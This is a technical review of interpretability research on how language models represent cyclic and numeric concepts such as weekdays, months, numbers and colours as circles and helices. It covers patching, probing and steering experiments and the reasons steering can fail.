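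Across the month questions, more than 60 per cent of these patches produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, so 114 also counted when the expected sum was 14. The researchers suggest that the extra hundred appears because month questions never need a hundreds digit, so the patch may not carry one. The patched model never answered with a month. It also gave different numbers for questions with the same correct month but different sums, such as 9 and 21, which both correspond to September. A rotation on a twelve-month circle would have put both sums at the same point.

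The patch also helps locate the model's errors. When asked which month comes twenty months after October, the model gave the wrong month, but the patched activation could still produce the correct sum, 30. Across the month questions the model got wrong, 63 per cent of patches recovered the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Patching also worked in the other direction, and the activation from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a month question with "February". At layer 18, such patches gave the expected answer in at least 40 per cent of cases for each cyclic task. For months, they succeeded about as often as the unmodified model answered correctly.

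The evidence is weaker for weekdays, which have no obvious numbering. When the researchers patched weekday questions into addition, the results were four off from what they expected with Monday as 1, so they renumbered Monday as 5. For the experiment described next, the best numbering made Saturday 0 and Monday 2. The two numberings differ, and the researchers chose both after seeing the results. They acknowledge that they do not understand how the model numbers weekdays.

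### Small circles for a base-ten number

The addition mechanism has circles of its own, but they do not have seven or twelve positions. The researchers trained pairs of linear probes on plain addition to read

sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T)

where n is the sum and T is a period. They call such waves Fourier features. Periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 were the clearest. The period-10 circle gives the last digit of the sum, and the period-2 circle shows whether it is odd or even. These periods fit base-ten numbers much better than they fit the week or the year.

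The same probes found circles with these periods in the activations for weekdays, months and hours, although they had seen only plain addition in training. To test whether the model used them, the researchers changed the probes' readings to those for another sum, n′. If a probe pair currently read a point at distance r from the centre, they moved the activation until the pair read

10r sin(2πn′/T) and 10r cos(2πn′/T)

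For "four months after March", the model's sum is 7. Setting the readings to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. This means moving from 252 degrees to 216 on the period-10 circle, and from 180 degrees to 0 on the period-2 circle. The researchers used periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays. These periods identify only a number's last digit, so they cannot distinguish January (month 1) from November (month 11). The researchers therefore added periods 20 and 50 for months and hours.

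On average, this steering moved probability to the intended answer in all four tasks. Transfer from addition to calendar questions is good evidence that the tasks share a representation, because a probe fitted to features found only in the addition prompts would be unlikely to work on the others. But the factor of 10 in the formula put the activation ten times as far from the centre of each circle as usual. The researchers suggest that such a large factor was needed because later computation may partly override changes to these features alone. Another possible reason is that they moved the activation along the probes' weights, which are good for reading a quantity but not necessarily for changing it. Despite the average results, steering largely failed when the question was about three months after January, though it worked for most target months when the question was about seven months after.

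More direct evidence comes from the neurons that perform the addition. Each neuron in this MLP computes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a smooth threshold function, multiplies the result by the other, and scales a fixed output vector by the product. The researchers selected 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, whose output vectors lay largely in the subspace for the result of plain addition. They then set either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with offsets of at most one cycle in the three cyclic tasks.

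| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 neurons | Without the 28 neurons | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

The model can do most of the computation with these neurons alone. Without them it still does better than guessing, so it must also have other ways to reach the answer. The neurons fall into groups that respond periodically to the sum, and each group's output vectors point into the plane that the probes found for the same period. For questions about hours, one of the two weighted sums in 17 of the 28 neurons depended mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset, so multiplying them combines the two inputs.

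The small periods also help separate neighbouring answers. On a circle with period 100, the numbers 13 and 14 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on the period-2 circle they are on opposite sides. When the researchers removed only the two neurons for odd and even sums, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

### How both results can be true

The two studies examined different stages of the computation. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token, and the effects were strongest in early layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found the addition at the last token in layer 18, after attention had brought the starting day and the offset there. A circle can supply the starting value even if the model calculates the answer in another representation. In that case, moving the starting value along the circle would change the answer, although the addition itself involves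 no rotation.

On this account, replacing August with October on the month circle changes the number that enters the sum from 8 to 10. The answer to "six months after August" then changes from February to April, just as it would if the model had rotated half a turn around the circle from October. The circle intervention therefore cannot distinguish the two methods, but cross-task patching can, because it shows the sum before the model converts it to a month.

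The conclusion that the circle is only an input code combines results from different models. The interventions on the circle used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while the addition mechanism comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which could differ from both. A researcher could test the whole account in Llama 3.1 8B by writing October onto the circle at the token "August", running the model to layer 18, and patching the last token's activation into a plain addition prompt. If the model converts the position on the circle to a number and adds, the patched model should answer 16 instead of 14.

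The model may still use the circle after the addition. A circle for the answer appears in later layers, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* did not investigate how those layers convert 14 to February. It also covered only questions that count forwards, and a model might use a different method to count backwards or to find the time between two months.

### Testing a number helix against simpler curves

The case for a fitted curve is stronger if it works better than plausible alternatives with a similar number of parameters. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made this comparison for the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They fitted the activation at the token for a number a with

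h(a) = C B(a)

where B(a) lists a itself and the values cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix C gives each of these nine functions a direction in activation space. With one period, the curve would be an ordinary helix, with a circular motion and a steady climb. With four, it winds around several circles at once while climbing along a single line.

To test the fit, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted point for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer to a + b. They repeated the test with the real activation for a, with the fitted circles but no linear term, with the top nine principal components, and with a ninth-degree polynomial. They also tried five other tasks. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer.

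| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

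For addition, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the real activation, compared with 37 per cent for the polynomial. It also did better than the nine main directions, even though no other nine directions keep more of the activation's variance. Addition must therefore depend on some directions in which the activation varies relatively little. The circles without the linear term did almost as well as the full helix, so most of the information that matters for addition is periodic.

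The nine main directions did better than the helix in three of the six tasks, and for rounded division the polynomial did just as well as the helix. In those three tasks, the model must use information about the number that is in the activation but not in the helix. A successful patching experiment on addition alone would not have revealed this.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran two of the controls that matter for flexible probes. In the first, they assigned the numbers to positions on the helix at random, and patching in the fitted points had no useful effect. This control is much stricter than it would be for seven weekdays, because a random order of 100 numbers would on average account for less than a tenth of the variance among their centroids. In the second, they fitted the helix to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in points for the remaining 20 per cent. The helix still did better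 than the main directions.

A separate calculation suggests that a model might use a helix rather than a line because even an almost perfect linear fit can be too imprecise for exact addition. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's number activations had an R² of 0.997. Adding positions on this line and choosing the nearest answer was correct less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself.

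The helix also appears in the result. At the last token, a nine-parameter helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the real activation well, and at some layers it did so better than 27 main directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model rotates the helices for a and b to produce the one for a + b, like the hand of a clock. This would require something like the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

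However, they could not find the model carrying out that calculation. Patching the curves at the input and the output showed that both matter, but not how the model gets from one to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fit for a + b was weaker, and they think that model probably uses a modified method. The 28 neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* are part of the missing mechanism in that model. They multiply readings of the inputs and write the result to circles with matching periods.

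### Removing a helix without much effect

Ablation can give the opposite result to patching. Todd and colleagues reported that removing a well-fitted helix from Llama 3.1 8B had little effect, even though the model needs the quantity the helix represents, the character count for line breaking. They defined the helix at layer 5 with three linear probes, one for the count and two for its sine and cosine with a period of 155 characters. In these coordinates, an ideal helix accounted for 69 per cent of the variance of the individual activations.

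When they set this three-dimensional subspace to zero, the line breaks hardly moved for widths up to 150 characters, the range used to fit the probes. The error increased only for longer lines. They then removed a different three-dimensional subspace, spanned by the main directions of the average activations for each count. At a width of 150, this raised the average error from 7.6 characters to 22.5. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect.

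The difference between reading and writing directions may explain this result. In the earlier example, a network stores a concept value z and an unrelated quantity n as (z, z + n). A probe reads z perfectly from the first coordinate, so its direction is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, z + n), from which a later layer can still recover z approximately. But changing z moves the activation along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (−n/2, n/2), which does not depend on z. The main directions of the averages show how the activation moves as the count changes, so they resemble (1, 1), while probe weights resemble (1, 0).

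The weak effect of removing the probe's helix therefore shows only that the model can do without these three readings for ordinary line lengths. The model may still use the count and its curved arrangement. The damage from removing the main directions of the averages shows that the model needs information in that subspace, but not that the information has to form a helix.

The same study's training experiments do not settle the question of shape. Training that moved the count activations towards an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when Todd and colleagues copied just the improved helix coordinates back into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes outside the helix.

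They found the same pattern with months. They trained a small set of added weights to move the representations of the starting month and the offset towards ideal circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy on sums up to 96 rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent. Training towards evenly spaced points on lines instead raised it to only 60.5 per cent, so the circular targets helped. But copying the improved circles into the original model gave just 37.3 per cent, while copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most gave 68.9 per cent. Those directions mainly carried the sum, which the training had not targeted. Making the input circles more regular led the model to represent their sum more clearly in another part of the activation.

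## Do the points between known values mean anything to the model?

On a smooth curve fitted through seven weekday averages, only those seven points come from data, and the fitting method supplies the rest. Researchers who steer along such a curve often assume the other points represent values in between, so that the point halfway from Monday to Tuesday means something like midnight, or "either Monday or Tuesday". In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta and colleagues call this the continuous manifold assumption. The alternative is that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, and the curve merely joins them.

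The assumption that points between the days have meaning needs two kinds of evidence. Ordinary inputs should produce activations at those points, since otherwise the model has had no occasion to learn what they mean. Moving an activation to one of those points should also change the model's behaviour to match an intermediate value. For example, if the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday means midnight, moving an activation there should change the hour the model predicts. Replacing Monday with Thursday provides neither kind of evidence, because both are known points.

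In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) sampled points evenly along a closed spline through the weekday centroids, so almost all of the points lay between days. They mixed each point into a model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. A second language model judged whether the text mentioned days, whether it was fluent and followed the prompt, and how evenly the samples covered the week. On a scale from 0 to 2, the spline scored 1.71 in Llama 3.1 8B and up to 1.93 in other models. These scores show that points between days keep the text on the subject of days, but not whether those points mean anything different from the nearest days. Seven separate states would score just as well, since each sampled point would produce one of the nearest days. In Llama, points scattered around the average weekday activation in a flat subspace scored even higher, at 1.81.

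### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues fitted a ring to Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated with all seven days. They then moved the layer-2 activation at the weekday token around the ring in equal increments. After each increment, they measured how far the model's output probabilities and its layer-28 activation at the final full stop had moved. Both hardly changed near a day and changed quickly between days, so a full lap produced seven steps. Steering at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly.

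A continuous representation can produce steps in the output if the model has to choose between seven names, so steps alone do not show that the model has discrete states. On the idealised circle described earlier, where the later layers score each day by an inner product, Monday's probability falls by 5 percentage points over the first fifth of the way to Tuesday and by 38 over the middle fifth.

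The sentences about trains reduce this problem because, at the full stop, the model isn't about to name a day. Weekday names had only 2.1 per cent of the probability there, compared with 73.9 per cent in arithmetic questions like "What day is two days after Monday?". The contrast between the days and the gaps between them also grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only in the final conversion to probabilities.

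### Mapping the sensitivity

The second test measured how strongly the later layers react to small changes. If x is the layer-2 activation and y the resulting layer-28 activation, then a small change δ in x changes y by about Jδ. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the derivative of each coordinate of y with respect to each coordinate of x. Its Frobenius norm combines them into one number:

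‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

The square of this norm is proportional to the average squared change in y when x moves a tiny fixed distance in a random direction. A low norm means that small disturbances have little effect on the later layers.

Earlier experiments suggest that a low norm indicates a natural state. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions in which small changes to an activation barely affected the output. These regions were absent in untrained models, and their boundaries sharpened during training. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, describe how later activations change little for most of an interpolation between two inputs and then change suddenly. Real activations in GPT-2 have these plateaus around them, but *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024)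 found none around artificial activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features.

Gupta and colleagues mapped the norm over the disc inside the ring and some way beyond it, at the points

μ + r(s(u) − μ)

Here s(u) is the point at position u on the spline, μ is the centre, and r runs from 0 at the centre to 1.6, with r = 1 on the ring. Sensitivity had seven minima on the map, each centred on a day, and low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel.

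The size of the effect depends on the direction of the small change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, measured on the ring.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions (Jacobian norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
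| Random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The large ratios all come from movement along the ring. That movement changes which day the activation most resembles, so these ratios largely measure the seven steps again. The other rows are a better test of whether the points between days are unusual states in general, and they show a modest effect in Llama and Mistral and almost none in GPT-2 XL.

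The weekday names account for part of the pattern. Their scores changed a lot during a lap, even when their probabilities were tiny. When Gupta and colleagues excluded all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output, the changes in the remaining probabilities were much smaller but still had seven peaks. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekdays' vectors than a random token's.

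Low sensitivity is also an imperfect sign of a natural state, because researchers do not yet know what causes plateaus. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) proposes that models suppress small disturbances as noise but preserve changes along the directions that carry features. Consistent with this, activations in six models were less robust along directions for concepts such as gender and wealth than along mixtures of two such directions. Sensitivity therefore depends on the direction of a change as well as the starting point, and a map of the norm alone averages over these differences.

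### Does the angle encode the time of day?

A point between Monday and Tuesday would most naturally represent a time of day. Engels and colleagues found that weekday activations formed separate clusters with nothing between them. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified weekday names. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next. They interpreted this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously, but they did not test whether moving an activation between days changes the time of day the model predicts.

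Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but no clock time moved the angle by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle were proportional to the time, 24 hours would cover the whole gap, and times near midnight would lie about 26 degrees from their day's centroid. At that rate, 6.3 degrees corresponds to only about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.

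Most of the information about clock time lay outside the weekday plane, which contained 0.2 per cent of the variation among the average activations for each hour. The activations varied most along a direction that followed the hour, and differences between hours accounted for 99 per cent of the variance along it. The next two directions formed the weekday plane.

To test control, the researchers used 84 prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a clock time and computed the average predicted hour, treating the 24 hours as a circle. Then they steered the activation at the weekday token at every layer from 2 to 28, setting each target relative to the unsteered activation so that the displacements did not build up across layers. They compared three ways of steering:

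- along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day
- along the average difference between "late" and "early" activations, after removing the part that pointed along the ring
- in a random direction at right angles to the ring.

They scaled the second and third displacements to the same length as the first. If position on the ring encoded time, moving halfway to the next day would change the predicted time by 12 hours. The move changed the average prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. The random displacement changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The late–early displacement moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier when applied in one direction and 1.1 hours later in the other, with consistent results across all 12 sentence openings.

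The late–early displacement changed the predicted hour, which rules out the simplest explanation for the ring's failure, that nothing done at the weekday token could change the hour. A probe confined to the weekday plane could pick up some information about the hour, because early and late times shift the angle in opposite directions. But the later layers did not use that shift to predict the hour, which makes it a clear case of a displacement that can be read but has no detected control over the prediction. The displacement that did control the prediction lay almost entirely outside the plane. A researcher who had found the shift with a probe and steered along it would have wrongly concluded that the model's representation of time could not be steered at this token.

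### Uncertainty between two days

A point between two days might instead mean that the model is unsure which day is correct. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The wording ranged from "always" for one day and "never" for the other, through "sometimes" for both, to the reverse. They recorded the layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

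As the wording became more balanced, activations moved towards the centre and stayed close to the spoke of one of the two days, meaning the line from the centre to that day's point on the ring. For pairs of days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 ring radii, while the average offset from the nearest spoke stayed at about a fifth of a day. Across all pairs, evenly balanced wording reduced the distance from the centre by 21 to 27 per cent. When the wording favoured the other day, 76 to 95 per cent of activations lay along that day's spoke.

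An average over all the balanced prompts would have hidden this. If half the activations lie 0.43 from the centre on Monday's spoke and half lie at the same distance on Wednesday's, their average lies 0.27 from the centre on Tuesday's spoke, where there are no activations. A curve fitted through such averages would seem to confirm that activations lie between the days when the model is uncertain.

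The result is less clear for neighbouring days, which matter most for the assumption. Their spokes are so close together that the two groups of activations did not separate cleanly when the researchers repeated the test with other wordings. The final full stop is also a poor place to look for the ring, because in ordinary text the ring shrank to roughly a tenth of its radius at tokens after the weekday.

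### Weekdays in ordinary text

Other concepts that no one has thought to test might lie in the gaps between weekdays. To check, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane, then projected the activations from the rest onto it. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average. Neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the activations spread well into the gaps.

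Much of it turned out to have nothing to do with the day. The researchers replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. In symbols, suppose the activation for context c and day d is

h(c, d) = a(c) + b(d) + e(c, d)

where a(c) is a shift that the context gives to every day, b(d) is the day's own position, and e(c, d) is what remains. Subtracting the average over the seven days removes a(c) completely. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. If each activation had varied independently, the subtraction would have reduced the scatter only to about 0.60. Context therefore mostly moves the whole ring and does not turn it.

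The model's later layers receive the activation without this correction, so activations from ordinary text do fall between the average positions of the days. Which day a position represents depends on the context, because a Monday in one context can lie where a Tuesday lies in another. This is a good reason to steer by adding a displacement to the original activation, as Gupta and colleagues did, instead of replacing the activation with a point on the average ring.

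The sensitivity map describes layer 2, while the tests on uncertainty and ordinary text used layer 28, which limits how well these results support each other. The case for seven discrete states would be stronger if tests at a single layer showed both that ordinary inputs avoid the gaps and that the model treats the gaps as boundaries.

### The case for a continuous ring

Wurgaft and colleagues found that probability shifted smoothly from one day to the next when they steered along a curve at layer 28. Gupta and colleagues reproduced both results on the same arithmetic questions, with the output changing smoothly when they steered the answer token at layer 28 and in steps when they steered the weekday token at layer 2. Their explanation is that few layers remain after layer 28, so changing the activation there changes the scores fairly directly, whereas after early steering the later layers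 can still pull the activation towards one day or another.

Late steering therefore gives graded control over the odds of two days, which is enough for some purposes. But an output split evenly between Monday and Tuesday does not show that the model represents a value between them, since averaging the scores of two discrete states would produce the same split. The disagreement is about the points between the days, not the circle itself. Engels and colleagues' definition of a multi-dimensional feature does not require continuity, and their main interventions used only the labelled points. Their sweep across the rest of the plane recorded only which day scored highest, so it could not reveal a value between two days.

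A defender of continuity can also object that the spline may be the wrong curve. If the model's intermediate states lay slightly off the spline, steering along it would miss them and find high sensitivity in the gaps. Gupta and colleagues chose the spline because other researchers steer along it, so their result applies to that practice whether or not a better curve exists. The objection applies less to the tests on time, uncertainty and ordinary text, which are based on where real inputs fall. Those tests cannot rule out that some other concept fills the gaps in text unlike the excerpts used.

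### What a continuous quantity would add

Weekdays may be a poor case for finding continuity, because the concept has only seven values. No ordinary input means "0.4 of the way from Monday to Tuesday", so there is no real activation to compare with the interpolated point. Colour would provide real activations for comparison, because there are many shades of orange between red and yellow, and a prompt can specify each of them exactly.

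Images provide some evidence that inputs fill such gaps. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), sequences of 11 images that changed gradually from yellow through orange to red produced representations that moved gradually between the two ends. This is evidence of the first kind, since the input was changed, and it doesn't show what happens when a researcher steers to an intermediate point.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, came closer to a full test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B about 900 prompts such as "The hex code {code} is for the color", where a hex code specifies the amounts of red, green and blue. The layer-19 activations formed a curved surface on which hue ran in a circle. They grouped the hues into five to ten bins, interpolated between the centroids of neighbouring bins, and steered the model along the resulting path. The probabilities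 of colour words changed smoothly but, as with the weekdays, a smooth shift from "red" to "orange" could be a changing mixture of two categories.

A more decisive experiment would fit the curve with some hues left out, then compare each interpolated point with the real activation for the missing hue. Patching both into the same prompt would show whether they have the same effect. The output should be a quantity that can take intermediate values, such as a hex code, because colour words would make the output change in steps, as the seven weekday names can. A sensitivity map from an early layer would also help. If sensitivity were lowest at the named colours, that would suggest the model sorts hues into categories, while uniform sensitivity around the circle would support a continuous representation.

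The choice of layer and colour scale would matter. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared distances between colour descriptions in six models with distances in CIE-LAB, a coordinate system designed to match how different colours look to people. Agreement scores ranged from about 0 to 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores for the colour names that people had given peaked in early to middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. Equal steps in perceived colour may therefore be unequal steps in the model's representation, so uneven sensitivity could reflect the wrong scale instead of discrete states. Comparing interpolated points with the real activations for the missing hues would help to distinguish these explanations.

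## When steering fails, how can curvature be told from other causes?

A probe can read a concept accurately even when adding a steering vector fails to change the model's behaviour as intended. Curvature alone can cause this failure on the weekday circle, but at least five other causes can produce it even when a concept lies along a straight line. Many documented failures also involve concepts with only two values, and two centroids cannot show whether a concept lies on a curve.

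### Probe weights on directions the model ignores

A probe trained by ordinary least squares can put most of its weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a linear probe gives to each principal component of the activations:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the activation's coordinate along that component and the concept value, σ² is the variance of that coordinate, n is the number of training inputs, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The method is ordinary least squares when λ = 0 and ridge regression when λ > 0.

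The trouble comes from dividing by a tiny variance. Suppose the concept value has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 8,000 inputs. A component with a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.5 with the concept gets a weight of 0.25. A component with a standard deviation of 0.01 that is unrelated to the concept still has a covariance of about 0.0001 with it by chance, and so gets a weight of about 1.1. With λ = 10,000, the first weight falls to 0.19 and the second to below 0.0001.

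Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. To test a direction, they replaced the activation's component along it with the component from another person's prompt. If the model uses that direction for the birth year, it should now predict the other person's decade. With the ordinary probe's direction, the mean squared error was 13.7 squared decades (a root-mean-square error of about 37 years), the same as without any intervention. A ridge probe's direction reduced it to 7.1 (27 years). Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction for its effect on the output, reached 6.4 (25 years). Both probes had been trained only to predict the year, but the ridge probe's direction was 26 degrees from the one found by distributed alignment search, while the ordinary probe's was 85 degrees from it.

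Testing a probe on new inputs may not reveal the problem. It did for birth years, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on new people. But in a small transformer that tracks the probabilities of three hidden states, the ordinary probe predicted those probabilities on new sequences with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error, yet steering with it had almost no effect.

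Birth-year activations varied more than 13 times as much along the ridge direction as along the ordinary probe's direction, so swapping values between people moved the activations much further along the ridge direction. The experiment therefore shows only that moving activations along the ordinary probe's direction has no effect within their natural range, and a larger move might still have one.

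Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compared directions of equal length. For each of 50 concepts in four language models, they found the 128 directions, out of several thousand, to which the output was most sensitive, and trained a linear probe that could use only those. Its median detection accuracy was 90.4 per cent, compared with 93.8 for an unrestricted probe. The restriction raised the median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, by 17 per cent in Llama and 118 per cent in Gemma, with the other two in between. The restricted probes often did no better than the plain difference between centroids, so the restriction mainly corrected a weakness of probe weights as steering vectors.

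To check whether the probe's weights caused the failure, a researcher can refit the probe with a stronger penalty, or restrict its directions, and steer again at the same layer and position. If steering now works, the original weights were the cause. If it only partly works, curvature may still be part of the cause. Even the best single direction for birth years missed by about 25 years on average, and Modell found a curve for release years in the same model.

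### Adding a vector that is only good for reading

A probe can also put its weights on directions that matter and still give the wrong vector to add, as in the earlier example of a network that stores (z, z + n). *The Information Geometry of Softmax* works out a better displacement for a model's final activation h. The model gives each token y a probability proportional to exp(h · γ_y), where γ_y is the token's output vector. The average output vector, weighted by these probabilities, is

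φ(h) = Σ P(y) γ_y

Instead of adding a multiple tw of the probe weights to h, dual steering looks for an activation whose average output vector is φ(h) + tw. For a small step of size ε, this means solving

C Δh = εw

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the current probabilities. In practice C is often impossible to invert, so the method adds a small constant to its diagonal. A theorem justifies the approach: among all activations with a given probe reading, dual steering finds the one whose output probabilities diverge least from the original ones.

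After "He is my", for example, steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". In tests on Gemma-3-4B, plain addition and dual steering both produced the target, but plain addition also moved probability to unrelated words. When the researchers steered the verb in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" towards the third person, dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", whereas plain addition temporarily favoured "to". So at the final activation, the target still moves, but this mistake causes side effects. It could do more harm in earlier layers, which the study did not test.

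Even if input-dependent steering helps, that is weak evidence that the concept is curved. In the equation, C depends on the current probabilities, so the best displacement differs between activations even though w is a single fixed direction.

One test is to steer with the difference between the centroids for the same two values instead of the probe weights, changing nothing else. If the centroid difference works from every starting value, the probe weights were the problem. If it works only from the value where the researcher measured it, curvature becomes a serious possibility.

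### A variable the model does not use there

An activation may contain a concept that doesn't influence the behaviour under study. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B for the realization effect, people's tendency to take more risk after a loss that is still open than after a settled one. They gave the model matched scenarios with open and settled outcomes and asked for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5.

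The difference between the two centroids at layer 18, computed from 756 pairs of prompts, separated the scenarios well. The settled version lay further along this direction in 91 per cent of 756 new pairs, and in 81 per cent of the pairs that asked for a wager. But when Walsh and Barkett added the direction at the final token, the median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose by 7 francs at a strength of +50 and by 12 francs at −50, so reversing the vector did not reverse the effect.

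The previous causes do not easily explain this. The vector came from centroids, not probe weights, and the weekday problem does not apply because there are only two values. The wager probably does not depend on this signal at layer 18 and the final token. The model might use the signal in another layer or at an earlier token, which the study did not test. The direction did slightly affect a different task. When the model labelled outcomes as "realized" or "paper", the share it called realized rose from 14 to 20 per cent at +100 and fell to 12 per cent at −100, although some of these prompts contained duplicated instructions.

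The study's main behavioural results pool 25 models, so it is also unclear how much Gemma's own wagers depend on whether an outcome is settled. This is worth checking before any steering. If rewriting the prompt from open to settled does not change the wager, steering has no effect to reproduce. If it does, the next step is to replace the whole activation with the one from the matched prompt. If that also fails to change the wager, the model is not using the concept at that layer and token, whatever the shape of the representation.

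A researcher can conclude too soon that a model barely uses the information a probe decodes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for the truth of statements in Gemma 2 9B, which was instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe changed the True/False answer for only 6 per cent of statements, compared with 1 per cent for random features. But removing the probe's whole direction changed 18 per cent of the answers.

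The aligned features had little effect partly because alignment ignores how strongly a feature is active. Tiwari and colleagues also ranked features by how sensitive the answer was to them. Sixteen features that ranked highly on both lists changed 12 per cent of answers, and larger sets chosen this way changed up to 27 per cent. A larger change to the activation does not explain the difference, since the 16 shared features accounted for only 6 per cent of the activation's length and the 16 aligned ones for 14 per cent. The model uses the variable here, but much of what the probe weights most heavily has little effect on the answer.

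### A signal entangled with other computation

Steering can also fail because the concept shares its direction with something else the model needs. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, proposes this explanation for a failure in medical question answering. Liu used the term overthinking for wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to questions it answered correctly in at least six of ten sampled attempts. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, modestly above the 66.7 per cent that always guessing the more common class would score.

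Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed linear steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably raised the model's accuracy. In three conditions where Liu examined the full text, steering did change between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers, but it introduced more errors than it corrected.

The geometry is consistent with entanglement. Only 12 per cent of the overthinking vector was specific to overthinking, and the rest lay along a direction common to several kinds of error. For refusal, which did respond to steering, the specific share was 99.9 per cent. Adding the common direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average, which shows that the harm came from removing this particular direction rather than from removing any dimension.

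Liu acknowledges that these results could also mean that correct reasoning itself depends on the overthinking direction. Timing may also be a problem, because the model could already have made its mistake by the time the signal is readable. The probe read the last token of a finished response. A probe at the end of the question, before the response began, was only 54.4 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

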